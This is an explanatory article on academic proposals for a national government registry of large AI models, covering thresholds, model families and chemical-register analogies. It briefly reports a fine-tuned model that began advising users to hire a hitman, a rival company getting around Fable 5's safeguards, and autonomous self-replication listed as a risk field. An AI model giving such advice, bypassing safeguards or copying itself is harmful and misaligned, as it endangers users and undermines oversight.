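# Academic proposals for a national registry of large AI models

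## What is a national registry of AI models, and who has proposed one?

A national registry of AI models is a government database in which developers would have to register very advanced AI models before offering them to the public. Each entry would name the developer and give basic facts about the model, such as its size, the data used to train it, and what the developer knows about its abilities and risks. Developers would not need to pass a test or get approval, but it would be illegal to sell an unregistered model or for customers to use one.

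In the United States, companies, securities brokers, food factories, makers of medical devices and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must already register with public bodies. The case for adding AI models developed in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, pointed out that officials knew only what companies had chosen to tell them about the new models, and that each company could only guess at what its rivals had.

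### Terms

A *model* here is a very large neural network. Hadfield (2026) describes how one works in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Software converts an input, such as a typed question, into a sequence of numbers. The network performs a huge number of additions and multiplications on them, and the software converts the result back into text. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, finds these operations by trial and error on training data. The resulting numbers are the model's *weights*, or parameters, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or adapt the model without paying to train it again.

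*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The totals are large enough to be written as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Compute serves as a measure of capability because more of it tends to produce a more capable model. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) use it, along with parameter count and the amount of training data, to decide which models must register. They would have preferred to measure dangerous capabilities directly, but judged the available tests too weak.

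A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or beyond the most capable level yet released. Writers single these models out for different reasons. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them by danger, as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Hadfield defines them by what the state does not know, setting her threshold at the point where officials can no longer keep track of the technology, regardless of where the risks begin. A government using the first definition could lose interest in a model once tests showed it to be harmless, whereas under Hadfield's, officials' lack of knowledge about a model is enough reason to register it.

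*Deployment* means making a model available to people outside the company that built it, through an app or an API (a connection that lets other firms' software send requests to the model). Use by the developer's own staff is *internal deployment*. The registry proposals tie the duty to register to deployment outside the company. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model could do harm earlier, for example if someone stole it or its developer lost control of it in testing. They still chose public release as the trigger because earlier registration would bring in less reliable information and many models that never reach the public.

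An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama 3. Llama 3 is not fully open-source, because Meta did not release the training data and code. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall them, and a government that removed the model from its registry could not disable existing copies.

Programmers already use "model registry" to mean a private database in which a team tracks versions of its own models, as the research organisation Convergence Analysis warned in a March 2024 survey of AI regulation. A government registry has little in common with this beyond the name. According to the survey, a government registry is distinctive because it targets individual models for regulation, while other schemes target companies, the supply of computing hardware or particular uses such as hiring. Hadfield's analogy is electricity, which governments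 regulate directly as well as through rules for the appliances that run on it.

### Registration, notification and licensing

When people start a company, they file its name, its address and the name of someone who will accept legal papers on its behalf. The state adds the company to a list that banks and customers can check. Registry staff don't evaluate the business plan. This is *registration*, which Hadfield defines as a legal condition of taking part in a jurisdiction that requires some government agency to know about the person, company, property or product.

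*Notification* is a lighter requirement. For example, a utility that plans to dig up a street sends the city a notice. The city may act on that information, but the notice creates no entry that the utility's customers would look up.

*Licensing* is much stricter. A doctor may not treat patients until a medical board has examined the doctor's training and granted a licence, which the board can refuse. A licence determines who may carry out an activity. McKernon and colleagues treat mandatory standards as a separate tool, which governs how people carry out the activity and which regulators often enforce only after a product is on sale. They recommend that a model registry include neither. In their view, both tools work in mature industries where regulators understand the risks and the remedies, and in 2024 the safety testing of AI models had not reached that stage. Their objection is about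 timing, and Hadfield and her co-authors also allowed for licences in 2023, calling registration a first step towards licensing where policymakers see a need for it, such as for models that help run the power grid.

Real laws mix these categories. Under the European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, companies register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year, but substances of high concern also need authorisation. Commentators mix the categories too. Convergence Analysis listed President Biden's executive order of October 2023 among the world's model registries because it covered models above a certain level of training compute. The order belongs under notification, because it required developers of those models to report to the government but did not make the report a condition of selling the model and gave buyers nothing to check.

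Registration is most like licensing when an agency removes an entry. An agency that can suspend registration can take a model off the market, even though the developer did not need the agency's permission to release it.

### The three main texts

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published the original commentary on 12 July 2023. Gillian Hadfield then held a chair in technology and society at the University of Toronto and had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was Carnegie's president and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Tim O'Reilly was the founder and chief executive of O'Reilly Media. Hadfield's tie to OpenAI is relevant because the commentary proposed setting the threshold near and slightly above the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the company would probably have been among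 the first to register.

Under the plan, governments would set up national registries for large generative models above a threshold of size and capability. Developers would be legally required to register those models and describe them to the registry in confidence. Deploying an unregistered model would be illegal, and so would using its services as a customer.

Hadfield and colleagues contrasted this with the European Union's draft AI Act, which would have put details of such models in a public database and attached other requirements to them. They wrote that their scheme need not impose any further obligations at that point, since existing law already prohibits many of the worst things people might do with a model.

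The short commentary left most of the registry's design open, and a long report in autumn 2024 filled it in. Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng wrote the report with Hadfield for Convergence Analysis, in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. Hadfield had by then taken up posts in government and computer science at Johns Hopkins University, starting on 1 July 2024 (*hadfield joining johns hopkins university*, 2024). The report compares existing registers for drugs, chemicals, nuclear materials and pathogens and takes design rules from them. It gives legislative drafters numerical thresholds, a list of facts to disclose, a duty to check each entry twice a year, a way to group related models under one heading, and fines set as a share of turnover. It also recommends that the registry collect only the information it needs for its purposes, and that most of this be information the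 developer already has.

Hadfield alone wrote the 2026 text, an essay that appeared as a preprint on 1 February 2026 and that July in a special feature on law and AI in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). By then Hadfield was a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins. The essay changes little in the design and mainly adds a theory of why registers exist. The theory builds on the political scientist James Scott's idea of *legibility*, the extent to which a state can see and identify what it governs. States mapped landholdings to tax them and imposed surnames to keep track of people. They later registered companies, cars and pesticides. Hadfield presents frontier models as the latest important thing that governments cannot see.

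The essay also proposes a separate register for AI agents, which are systems that take a general instruction, make a plan and carry it out by sending emails, signing contracts or running code. Hadfield borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who imagined telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Such an agent might sign supply contracts, hire people and set prices, and a supplier with a complaint would need to know whom to sue. Company law solved a similar problem by requiring each company to record an address for legal papers, so that nobody has to track down the shareholders. Hadfield wants an equivalent for agents. The entry could name a responsible person or firm, or the agent itself if legislatures one day let agents own property and appear in court in their own right.

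Entries in the model register are confidential and for the government's use, but entries in the agent register would have to be public because an agent's trading partners and the courts need them.

### Related designs

Other scholars of the period proposed different ways for governments to see more of what AI companies were doing. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments themselves test commercially available systems, follow scores on public benchmarks and analyse the flow of research papers. Their proposal included no registry or reporting scheme and placed no new obligations on developers, since it ruled out any access to company information beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. Much of the monitoring relied on researchers continuing to publish openly.

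Companies then began to publish less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to disclose the model's training compute or design. Mulani and Whittlestone responded that year with *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, which proposed a voluntary pilot. Developers would send the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence a report on a model's compute and capabilities, ideally at least a month before training began, with fuller versions during training and around release. A policy manager and two technical experts could run the scheme. Mulani and Whittlestone made it voluntary because they feared that compulsion might reduce the amount and quality of what companies shared.

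Anderljung and colleagues published their paper in the same month as the Carnegie commentary. Its 24 authors include Hadfield, whose listed affiliations include OpenAI. They propose three building blocks for regulating frontier models: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to give regulators visibility, and mechanisms to make developers comply, which might include licences. The paper supports registration but does not offer a design for a register. Its section on visibility instead discusses voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers.

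*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), again with Hadfield as a co-author, sets out a detailed reporting scheme. Developers would tell government about their current and upcoming training runs. They would share information about risks, accidents and near misses more widely, with independent experts and with other developers that contributed their own reports. Governments could leave the scheme voluntary or write it into law. Either way, a model could be sold lawfully without being entered in a database.

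The registry would require less information than these schemes. Kolt and colleagues would have the government learn about a model while it is still in training, and about near misses as well, whereas the registry needs only a description by the time of release. But the registry adds a penalty, since a developer that doesn't provide the description loses the right to sell. Reporting still has advocates. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls at a minimum for compulsory reports on capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of hardware, along with whistleblower protection. These minimum measures do not include a register of models.

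A small group of people wrote the designs from 2021 to 2024. Jess Whittlestone co-wrote three of the four related papers and Hadfield co-wrote two, and some of their co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Anthropic. Their agreement that governments see too little is therefore weaker evidence than the number of papers might suggest, though the participation of company employees indicates that at least some insiders thought disclosure was workable.

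## How would a registry help governments write later rules?

Hadfield's case for registration starts from the fact that before officials can inspect a factory, fine a broker or recall a car, they have to know that it exists and who is responsible for it. In many trades, regulators and courts use a register to identify the people and things they act on. Losing registration can also serve as a penalty. A stockbroker who breaks the rules, for example, can lose the registration and with it the right to trade.

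Until late 2022 this was enough for AI. Engineers built most systems for one job, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones or predicting whether a borrower would repay. The tumour detector was part of a registered medical device and the credit model belonged to a bank, so existing regulators knew whom to ask. The European Union's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, followed the same pattern and borrowed its methods from product-safety law.

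General-purpose models don't fit the pattern. One model may draft contracts in one office and answer medical questions in another, and rules for those products don't cover the underlying model. Officials also can't predict from published science what the model will do. When an aircraft's autopilot fails, engineers can trace the fault to code that a person wrote. Hadfield contrasts this with an experiment in which researchers trained a publicly available model on examples of insecure computer code. The model wrote insecure code, but it also advised users unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman, and nobody knows why the training had that effect.

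The companies that build large AI models hold most of the knowledge about them. Frontier developers keep their methods as trade secrets, whereas an inventor who gets a patent must publish how the invention works. Training a comparable model costs tens of millions of dollars, more than academic researchers can spend. A safety agency can buy a car and crash it, but an outsider who tests a model through its API can't tell which filters shape the answers or whether the company has changed the model since the test.

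Hadfield concludes that registration should come before substantive rules. Leading scientists disagree about the danger of AI. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think it could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, finds the idea ridiculous. A legislature that tried to settle this disagreement before asking for information would be waiting for evidence that only the companies have. Hadfield's threshold for registration does not depend on risk, because a risk-based threshold would require officials to know already which models are risky.

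McKernon and colleagues are less strict about this, and their proposal includes some guesses about danger. They want the registry to cover models that could cause significant harm, and would lower the registration threshold for models trained mainly on subjects such as biological weapons.

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) advise lawmakers to identify the harm first, then the actor best placed to prevent it. Their advice is mainly about laws that restrict what people do, so a legislature could follow it and still set up a registry. But it also matters for the registration form, because deciding which facts to ask for takes some idea of what might go wrong.

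*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), which analyzes the 409 entries in Canada's register of the federal government's own AI systems, similarly concludes that the way a register classifies systems helps define what counts as AI.

### The four purposes

McKernon and colleagues propose four purposes for a register, the most immediate of which is monitoring. If the register recorded the compute, data and size of every frontier model, officials could use scaling laws, the measured relationships between those quantities and a model's abilities, to estimate when a given ability might arrive. They could also share entries with other governments in an emergency, much as national registers of nuclear material support non-proliferation work.

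A registry is also meant to help governments enforce rules, including existing laws such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons. To enforce a rule about models with certain features, officials need to know which models have them and whom to contact. Hadfield and colleagues added in 2023 that most harmless developers would register, so anyone who evaded the duty would merit a closer look. This approach works only if someone notices the unregistered model by other means.

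Officials could use the registry to sort models by the facts in their entries and write rules for one class at a time. The staff who read the entries would learn to judge test results, a skill now concentrated in industry. Hadfield calls the registry a "seed crystal" for any specialised agencies that the evidence might justify, and expects its findings to lead other departments to write rules too.

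The 2024 report lists nine examples of what could later attach to an entry. Six of them show how differently the rules would use it:

| Later rule | What it would require | What the entry would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Developers report accidents | The identity of the model involved |
| Outside evaluations | Independent testers examine a model | The developer's own results, for comparison |
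| Audits | Government inspects a laboratory or model | Features or risks that justify choosing it |
| Scaling policies | Safety measures rise with capability | Test results and training compute |
| Tiered access | Fewer people may use the most powerful models | Capabilities and known risks |
| Licences | Developers need approval for some models or uses | Capabilities, uses and compute |

The other three are impact assessments, compulsory off-switches for very capable models, and laws aimed at a particular class of model. McKernon and colleagues deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but critics fear it would become a licensing system.

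### From an entry to a rule

Suppose a US register holds twelve models, and four developers have tested whether their models help a novice with laboratory work on viruses. The 2024 design doesn't require any particular test, but developers must describe the tests they ran, including the methods, the scores and, where possible, the result on each question. Registry staff notice that three of the four models score much higher than the fourth, which is similar in size. The entries for those three list biological data among the training material.

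The pattern might be a coincidence, and the staff need comparable numbers to find out, which they may not have. Hadfield describes current red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as largely ad hoc and constantly shifting. If one developer set multiple-choice questions and another watched novices at a laboratory bench, their scores would be hard to compare. Officials could ask all twelve developers to run the same test, but they couldn't require it under a register limited to existing information. A developer could also avoid filing an awkward result by never running the test, and the prospect of a new rule would make that more tempting.

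Keeping the registry does not by itself give an agency power to regulate models, so an agency with authority from Congress would have to write the rule. If that were a health agency, for example, it would need access to the registry's confidential entries. It would also need facts that no entry contains, such as how much help a novice could already get from textbooks and what the proposed remedy would cost.

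Confidentiality also complicates rulemaking, because American agencies normally publish a proposed rule with the evidence behind it, then invite comments and answer them. Staff could publish combined figures instead of each company's results, but with only four models, readers might guess the individual results. A government laboratory could repeat the tests and publish its own findings, but that would cost more.

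A later rule might require an outside test before release for any model that exceeds a set level of compute, was trained on biological data, and has downloadable weights. Developers would already have reported all three traits to the registry, so officials could quickly list the models covered. Such definitions soon become outdated, however. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model whose base model had apparently cost under $6 million for its final training run. They would let an agency define the models covered and update the definition.

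*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes statutes that cover large developers instead of particular models. Lawmakers could still use registry entries as evidence when writing such a law, but the entries would no longer determine whom it covered.

Hadfield also doubts that agencies can write the technical details themselves. With Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, she has proposed *regulatory markets*, in which government sets only the required outcome. For example, it might require that a model not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private firms would compete to design tests for that outcome and apply them to developers. Registry data could help officials choose the outcome and judge whether the firms' methods achieve it.

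Governments sometimes act on little information. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. According to the think tank Third Way, no systematic evaluation had found Fable riskier than other models. Another company had found a way around its safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier evaluations. Under the 2024 design, developers would report successful attempts to bypass safeguards, so a registry might have let officials check whether rival models had similar weaknesses.

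### Chemicals and pathogens

The European Union's chemicals register, REACH, demands far more than a model registry would. Companies must submit a substance's identity and uses along with safety and toxicological data, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and national authorities evaluate what they send. Registering the chemicals already on the market took ten years and nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*

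These data have led to rules. Over the five years to 2021, ECHA used company information to add 71 chemicals to the EU's harmonised hazard list because they might cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, the Food Packaging Forum reported. From 2019 to 2021, the agency also assessed about 3,800 substances in groups. About a quarter needed further risk management, according to a notice carried by Chemycal, and some of those went onto the European Commission's list of planned restrictions. The rest needed no further action for the time being, so the register also gave officials grounds for not regulating them yet.

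ECHA has collected data much faster than it has checked them. By 2025 it had completed compliance checks on just over 30% of the substances registered before 2019 in volumes above 100 tonnes a year, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). ECHA's *Five years on* (2026) reports that dossiers have improved but many substances still await full evaluation. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) also reports late updates and overworked scientific committees. A regulation text from the Council of the EU cites inadequate data sharing between public authorities as a reason for building a common chemicals database. A model registry would have far fewer entries to check, but they would go out of date sooner.

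REACH also included powers to restrict substances across the EU, so officials who found a problem already had the legal authority to make a rule. The proposed model registry would leave most such powers to later legislation.

The US Federal Select Agent Program lists pathogens and toxins already known to be dangerous and keeps a database of the organisations that handle them. Each organisation reports a responsible contact, the agents it holds, the people with access and its safety and security measures. Inspectors confirm the details, and officials run background checks. In 2024 the program conducted 196 inspections and denied 18 people access. Officials mainly use the database to apply existing rules.

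Evidence for changing the programme has often come from outside the register. After the anthrax incidents of 2001, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found weaknesses in an earlier version of the programme. *Homeland Security* (2002), a GAO report, records that officials agreed to improve it. A later GAO audit, *High-Containment Laboratories*, examined cases in which laboratories had failed to inactivate a pathogen completely. The programme counted 10 between 2003 and 2015, and GAO found 11 more. A key reason the total was uncertain was that the reporting forms did not require laboratories to identify such incidents. Regulators using an AI registry could miss a danger in the same way if nobody had thought to put it on the form.

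### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, also want governments to gather information before writing rules, though they do not propose a registry. Under their strategy of "radical optionality", governments would avoid overregulating in the short term while building the capacity to regulate well if the need became clear.

The strategy rests on four assumptions. The first is that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. The third is that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. The fourth is that governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, because they must recruit scarce experts, set up secure channels for information and design lawful powers. Winter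 and Bullock leave the defence of the first assumption to others. They accept that most of their measures would be redundant if progress stalled. Hadfield's argument depends less on forecasts, because officials already struggle to understand models in wide use.

Winter and Bullock also draw on history to argue for waiting to write detailed rules. Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. They think reporting requirements avoid this problem because they place little burden on companies and leave later choices open. By their estimate, a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of assembling the test results and security details for those emails.

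Some proposals would start with reporting requirements and add audits later. They also recommend "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. A registry filing could trigger such a rule, for instance when a developer reports a test score above a set level.

They concede that a government with more capacity to regulate might use it too early or unwisely. They answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and that powers to gather information are hard to abuse. That reassurance does not cover the stronger power in Hadfield's registry to suspend a model's entry.

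## Which models would have to register?

In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues proposed a rough threshold for registration, near and slightly above GPT-4 in size and capabilities. Developers need to know before releasing a model whether the law requires them to register it, but only OpenAI could have turned this threshold into a number, because it had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute. The wording also left unclear whether a model had to exceed GPT-4 in both size and capabilities or in just one.

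McKernon and colleagues put numbers on the threshold in 2024. They offered the numbers as an example, chosen to exclude every model released before January 2024 and to include the next generation. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- The training data came to at least 10^14 tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.
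- The model has at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning parameters that it uses for a typical input.
- The developer used at least 10^23 operations and the model has a link to a high-risk field. Either the developer trained it mainly on data about that field, or someone has shown that it lowers the barrier to entering the field.

The high-risk fields are nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people, biology (including biological weapons and design tools), cybersecurity, and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy and improve itself). Governments could adapt the list to their own security concerns.

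The figure of 10^23 operations comes from President Biden's executive order, which applied it only to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. McKernon and colleagues extended it to the other fields and to any model with a demonstrated ability. By current standards, 10^23 operations is very little. OpenAI used about three times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020. Nearly every general-purpose model on sale today exceeds that threshold, so whether it must register depends on what someone has shown it can do.

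### Why size stands in for capability

Tests of a model's danger were weak in 2024 and many standard benchmarks had become too easy, so McKernon and colleagues relied on scaling laws instead. These laws describe how a model improves as its developer increases the parameters, the training data or the compute, with larger gains when all three grow in the right proportions.

Compute is also easy to calculate from the number of chips and how long they run. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas test results are available only afterwards.

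The three measures overlap, but a developer can trade one against another by training a small model on a huge amount of text or a huge model on less. Some models also use only a small fraction of their parameters for any given token. McKernon and colleagues found a model with 1.6 × 10^12 parameters, most of them probably inactive at any moment, so they based the condition on active parameters.

They also warned that these measures would become less accurate over time. Better training methods were halving the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every eight or nine months, so the thresholds would need continual revision.

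### Three invented models

As a rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, each active parameter takes part in roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the learning algorithm calculates how to adjust the parameter.

For a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens, the calculation is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25.

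| Invented model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a general chatbot | 4 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^13 | 7.2 × 10^25 | Exempt |
| B, a larger chatbot | 1.2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.44 × 10^26 | Registers |
| C, a biology model | 10^10 | 2 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Registers |

Model B meets two conditions, one for compute and one for active parameters. If its developer had trained it on half as many tokens, it would have used exactly as much compute as model A, but the developer would still have had to register it because of its active parameters. Model C used one six-hundredth of model A's compute, but its developer trained it mainly on biological data.

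Model A would lose its exemption if someone showed, for example, that it makes cyber-attacks easier. Further training could also end the exemption. The rule of thumb covers only the first stage, *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. McKernon and colleagues would also count later stages, such as *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and the learning algorithm rewards good results. Another 2.8 × 10^25 operations of such training would bring model A to the threshold.

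Under the proposal, developers could report compute figures within 10% of an independent assessment. A developer whose model used 1.05 × 10^26 operations could therefore report 9.5 × 10^25 and appear exempt, so a statute would have to specify how to treat models close to the threshold.

### Model families

Developers rarely release a single model. GPT-3 was a family of eight when OpenAI published it, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty models. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers group similar models into a family and fully describe only the most capable version on each measure. They borrow this approach from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lets a company register several strengths of the same medicine together but requires a separate entry for a different delivery mechanism.

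A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded its model family's previous best by about 20% in parameters, compute or training data, or by a similar margin on a test of a dangerous ability. It could also need one if it reached a set score, such as 80% on a test of autonomous replication. For any other version, the developer would report only the name.

Suppose the developer of model B trains it further and releases B2, with a total of 1.64 × 10^26 operations. That is 14% more than B, so the developer reports only the name. The developer then releases B3, at 1.87 × 10^26 operations, which is 30% more than B but only 14% more than B2. Since the proposal compares each version with the most capable one before it, the developer could argue that B3 doesn't need a full entry either. Measuring from the last full entry would prevent this. The twice-yearly review of entries would also pick up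 the change, though perhaps months late.

McKernon and colleagues suggest requiring a full entry for a version released more than, say, three years after the first registration. But they would also require a new family after two years, and a new family needs a full entry, so the three-year limit would have no effect.

Every version in a family would have to share the same security requirements and open-weight status, and any later rule that applied to one version would apply to all. This would discourage developers from putting all their models in one family to save paperwork, because a small, harmless model grouped with the company's flagship would take on the flagship's obligations.

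### Registration at release

The 2024 design ties registration to public release, but several of the registers that McKernon and colleagues studied apply at an earlier stage. Drug companies register with the FDA before clinical trials, pesticide makers register before manufacturing begins, and nuclear facilities go through review from the design phase.

McKernon and colleagues find that these cases share the principle of registering a product before it can harm the public. They think an AI model reaches that point at release, because a much wider range of people can then use it, and some will find ways to exploit it that the developer had not expected. A developer registering a model during training also couldn't yet report test results or the compute used for fine-tuning. McKernon and colleagues think governments should eventually see models during development, but expect this to require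 far more public infrastructure and cooperation from companies.

Requiring registration at release would leave out models that a company uses only internally, which can be its strongest. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

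Companies also use their models for AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A model could help build its successors for months without appearing in the registry. By Hadfield's own reasoning, this is a serious gap, because officials know least about the models that nobody outside the company can use. Hadfield discusses internal use only for a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own operations, and leaves open whether that business should have to check the model's registration.

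Voluntary access for outsiders fills part of the gap. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. A confidential government registry could receive such evidence without publishing it.

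The form might include what Anthropic proposes to measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which is how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. A separate notification duty would suit this information better than a registry entry, because an internal model has no customers who could check that it is registered.

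### The compute line in 2026

Recent evidence has weakened the case for a threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models. In early 2025, Anthropic had told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, though it expected future models to be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

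In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the low figures include reinforcement learning. Leaving it out therefore does not explain them. But "most" allows for exceptions. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10^26. Nesov guessed that the smaller Opus 4 models had about 450 billion active parameters and used 60 training tokens per active parameter. By the rule of thumb, that comes to 7.3 × 10^25, almost the same as for the invented model A.

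The amount of training data is no more reliable as a measure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

The 2024 test might still cover many of the Claude models through its condition on high-risk fields. A model that used 7 × 10^25 operations is at 700 times the minimum of 10^23, so it would have to register once someone had shown that it lowers the barrier to cyber-attacks. McKernon and colleagues added this condition mainly for specialised models, but much of the test's coverage of general models now depends on it. They do not say who must show that a model meets the condition or how strong the evidence must be.

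Hadfield writes that open-weight models fall short of the frontier because they are considerably smaller than GPT-4. Outsiders can't check this by parameter count, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's, but the claim looks wrong if size is measured by training compute. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 1.6 × 10^13 tokens. At the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, roughly twice the usual outside estimate for GPT-4.

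Open models are now far more capable than GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A registry that used GPT-4's capabilities as its threshold would therefore include it. Under a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, a leading open model could escape registration, as many Claude models would. That would be a serious omission, because a developer cannot recall weights after release.

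### Lower and moving thresholds

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, IT之家 reported. The European Union already uses 10^25 for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

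The trend that McKernon and colleagues cited leads to much the same figure. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months, it falls by a factor of eight to ten over the 27 months from September 2024 to December 2026. A model that would have taken 10^26 operations to train at the start of that period would take about 10^25 at the end. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 would be too high by the same factor in the first half of 2029, so the law would need a formula for updating the number or an agency with power to revise it.

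Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the registry's purpose. If the purpose is to find dangerous models, the threshold should fall as more efficient training reduces the compute needed to build them. Hadfield wants the registry to keep officials informed about the frontier, so her threshold would rise with the most capable models, and officials could stop requiring registration for older kinds of models once they understood them.

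A lower threshold also brings in more developers, including smaller ones, and McKernon and colleagues did not want to fill the registry with thousands of low-risk models. Some developers would be hard to find. backslashN worries that if frontier models need so little compute, governments can no longer rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov answers that the most dangerous abilities may still need a lot of compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that better methods have since cut the requirement to about a third, so a rival would still need around 10^26 to match it.

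### Capability tests

A capability threshold would more directly measure what officials care about. Some developers already set such thresholds for themselves, deciding in advance what level of ability would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices attempt a simulated part of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, so that researchers can compare their success.

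Test scores are harder to interpret than counts of operations. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. This is a strong objection to the 20% rule for new versions. A rise from 40 to 48 points and a rise from 80 to 96 are both 20%, but they may represent very different gains. The objection is weaker against a simple threshold, which only requires officials to judge whether a model has reached a certain level.

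The larger problem with a capability threshold is that developers would have to run a test to find out whether they had to register, whereas the 2024 design requires no particular test. It would also give developers a reason to test badly. The law could require tests only for models above a low compute threshold, but it would then have to specify the tests.

### Perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (November 2026) argues that developers should compare models by *perplexity*, a measure that falls between compute and capability. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of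 the loss. A model that assigned the right token a probability of one quarter every time would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

Pachocki wanted to help companies pace development by having them agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A legislature could adapt the idea by requiring registration of any model whose perplexity on a standard text is below a set limit.

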